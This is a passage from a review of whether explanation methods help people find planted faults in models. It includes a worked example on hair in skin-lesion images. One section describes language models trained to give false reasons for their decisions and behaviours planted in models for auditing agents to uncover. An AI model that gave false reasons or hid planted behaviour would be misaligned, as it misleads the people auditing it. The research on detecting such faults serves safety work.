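Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, since no group's median rating fell below the midpoint. That seems a little too harsh, because even without a warning, people with heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while people without explanations rated them the same. The rating is also an indirect measure of whether people noticed the fault, since in pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion and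 argues that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations.

Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that a model was faulty by adding the planted signal to images that lacked it and checking that the prediction switched to the linked class more than 85% of the time. This counterfactual test works only if one already knows the signal. A counterfactual search could in principle add a signal such as a tag without being told about it, provided that its generator can draw one.

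Sixt and colleagues tested counterfactuals by asking 240 people which attributes of the invented animals mattered to the classifier. Some people saw counterfactuals, some saw concepts that a program had found automatically, and some saw only a grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's score. Overall, the counterfactuals did about as well as the grid, though they helped people judge some attributes more accurately. The concepts did worse than the grid. These counterfactuals also had an advantage that most lack. The classifier could run backwards to draw them, so no separate generator could add changes of its own. An engineer should probably look at a sorted grid of ordinary predictions before generating any explanations.

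Olson and colleagues got a more encouraging result with two programs that played Space Invaders equally well, one of which was faulty because it couldn't see its own ship. After watching videos of both, 57% of one group of 30 people identified the faulty program. After seeing generated counterfactuals, 90% did, and 60% also named what it couldn't see, which nobody in the group had done after the videos alone. A second group of 30 saw real game scenes instead of generated ones. These were the closest scenes, out of 25 million, in which the program had acted differently. The share of this group who identified the faulty program went from 63% to 47%, a drop that could be due to chance, and only 17% named the fault.

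The real scenes were realistic, but they often differed from the original in many ways. In some, the ship was in a different position, which hid the fault. The generated scenes never moved the faulty program's ship, so the clue was that its position stayed the same across ten explanations. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports the same pattern with another generator. Its counterfactuals did not move the ship for the faulty program but sometimes moved it for the normal one.

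But the task was much easier than ordinary debugging. People knew that one of the two programs was faulty, and they chose its blind spot from a list of four. They also had a sound program for comparison, which an engineer with a single suspect model doesn't have.

### Planted faults in language models

Recent experiments use language models, which can also give reasons for their own answers. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as one based on three of ten facts about a car. They trained some of the models to state the real rule as their reason, some to state a false one, and some to give no reasons. An agent saw ten decisions by a model and had to predict others. The table shows how often the agent predicted correctly, depending on what else it saw.

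| Also shown to the agent | Models trained to give true reasons | Models trained to give no reasons | Models trained to give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| RelP scores | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

True reasons raised accuracy a lot, while false ones lowered it by only about two points, which is within the margin of error. False reasons may have had little effect because the agent could compare them with the model's ten real decisions. They harmed its understanding of the rule more than its predictions, and it named the wrong facts more often than it did with no reasons.

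RelP uses the network's gradients to estimate how much each fact in the input contributed to the decision. Gradients measure how the output responds to a very small change in the input, so RelP is closely related to counterfactual explanations. It helped whether or not the stated reasons were true. Most other methods based on the models' internals made no reliable difference.

A user can also fail to act on useful evidence that a tool finds. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an investigating agent various tools for finding behaviours planted in 56 language models, but tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help it. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), three tools that used a model's internal activity all helped an agent discover a planted racial bias, but one of them lowered the rate of discovery by 0.21 for a bias about age. With ordinary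 prompts, the agent found a bias more easily if the model tended to mention it, so success in such trials depends partly on how the researchers planted the fault.

Rachum and colleagues propose scoring an explanation by how well a program works after someone uses the explanation to repair it. This score should be harder than a rating to inflate with a plausible but useless explanation. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) had suggested comparing test performance before and after a repair. In the new benchmark, a language model will do the repairs, and it can use an explanation method repeatedly to test its ideas. Some runs will have no explanation method, because a good programmer might find the fault just by reading the code. Others will include a plain description of the fault, to show how much a perfect explanation could help. Rachum and colleagues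 have published only the design and have no results yet.

### Checking a suspicion about hair

An engineer can run a small version of such a test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a claim about a fault is testable only if it names a stable cause, predicts what will happen when someone changes that cause, and specifies in advance what would count as success or failure. "The classifier is confused by hair" is too vague. A better hypothesis is that hair causes certain errors, and that removing the hair will fix them without causing new ones.

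Suppose she has 100 skin images with hair and 100 without, all of them relabelled. The classifier gets 30 of the hairy images wrong and 10 of the others, a gap of 20 points. This supports the hypothesis, but the two sets may differ in other ways. She finds that the images come from two clinics and splits the errors by clinic.

| | With hair | Without hair | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 28 errors in 80 (35%) | 6 errors in 20 (30%) | 5 points |
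| Clinic B | 2 errors in 20 (10%) | 4 errors in 80 (5%) | 5 points |
| Both | 30 errors in 100 (30%) | 10 errors in 100 (10%) | 20 points |

Within each clinic, the gap is only 5 points. Most of the overall 20-point gap arises because Clinic A's images are harder for the classifier and most of the hairy images come from there. These figures are rough, since two of the groups have only 20 images each, but they are enough to make her doubt that hair is the main problem.

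Next, she removes the hair from all 100 hairy images, including those the classifier got right. This corrects 6 predictions and causes no new errors, so the error rate falls from 30% to 24%, closing 6 points of the 20-point gap. If the edit only changed borderline predictions at random, with fixes and new errors equally likely, the chance of all six changes being fixes would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. So hair removal probably helps, by about as much as the comparison within clinics suggested.

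The software that removes the hair also smooths the skin, and that might have corrected the predictions. To check, she can apply the same software to strips of bare skin in the same images, like the placebo reruns for agents. If that corrects the same six predictions, hair was not the cause. She can also draw hairs on the hairless images, which should produce new errors if the hypothesis is right. Hair removal may understate the effect of hair, though, because the software can't restore the part of a mole that a hair was covering.

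If she had stopped at the first counterfactual, she would have collected more pictures of hairy skin, which might have prevented about 6 of the 30 errors. Something else must explain the other 14 points of the gap. For example, Clinic A's camera may produce different colours. If so, adjusting the colours before classification might help with both hairy and hairless images.

She has to test any repair on new images, because she formed her hypothesis from the old ones and they would tend to favour it. She also needs enough new images. If she tested the old classifier on one set of 100 hairy images and the repaired one on another, a fall from 30 errors to 24 could easily be due to chance. Running both classifiers on the same new images makes the comparison much more sensitive. Delzer and Bender found that validation sets often contain too few examples of the rare group for choosing reliably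 between repairs. Here the rare groups are hairless images from Clinic A and hairy ones from Clinic B, so she should collect more of both before the test. If the colour adjustment lowers the error rate for all of Clinic A's images but leaves the 5-point gap unchanged, she has repaired a fault that wasn't part of the original counterfactual and still has to fix the problem with hair.
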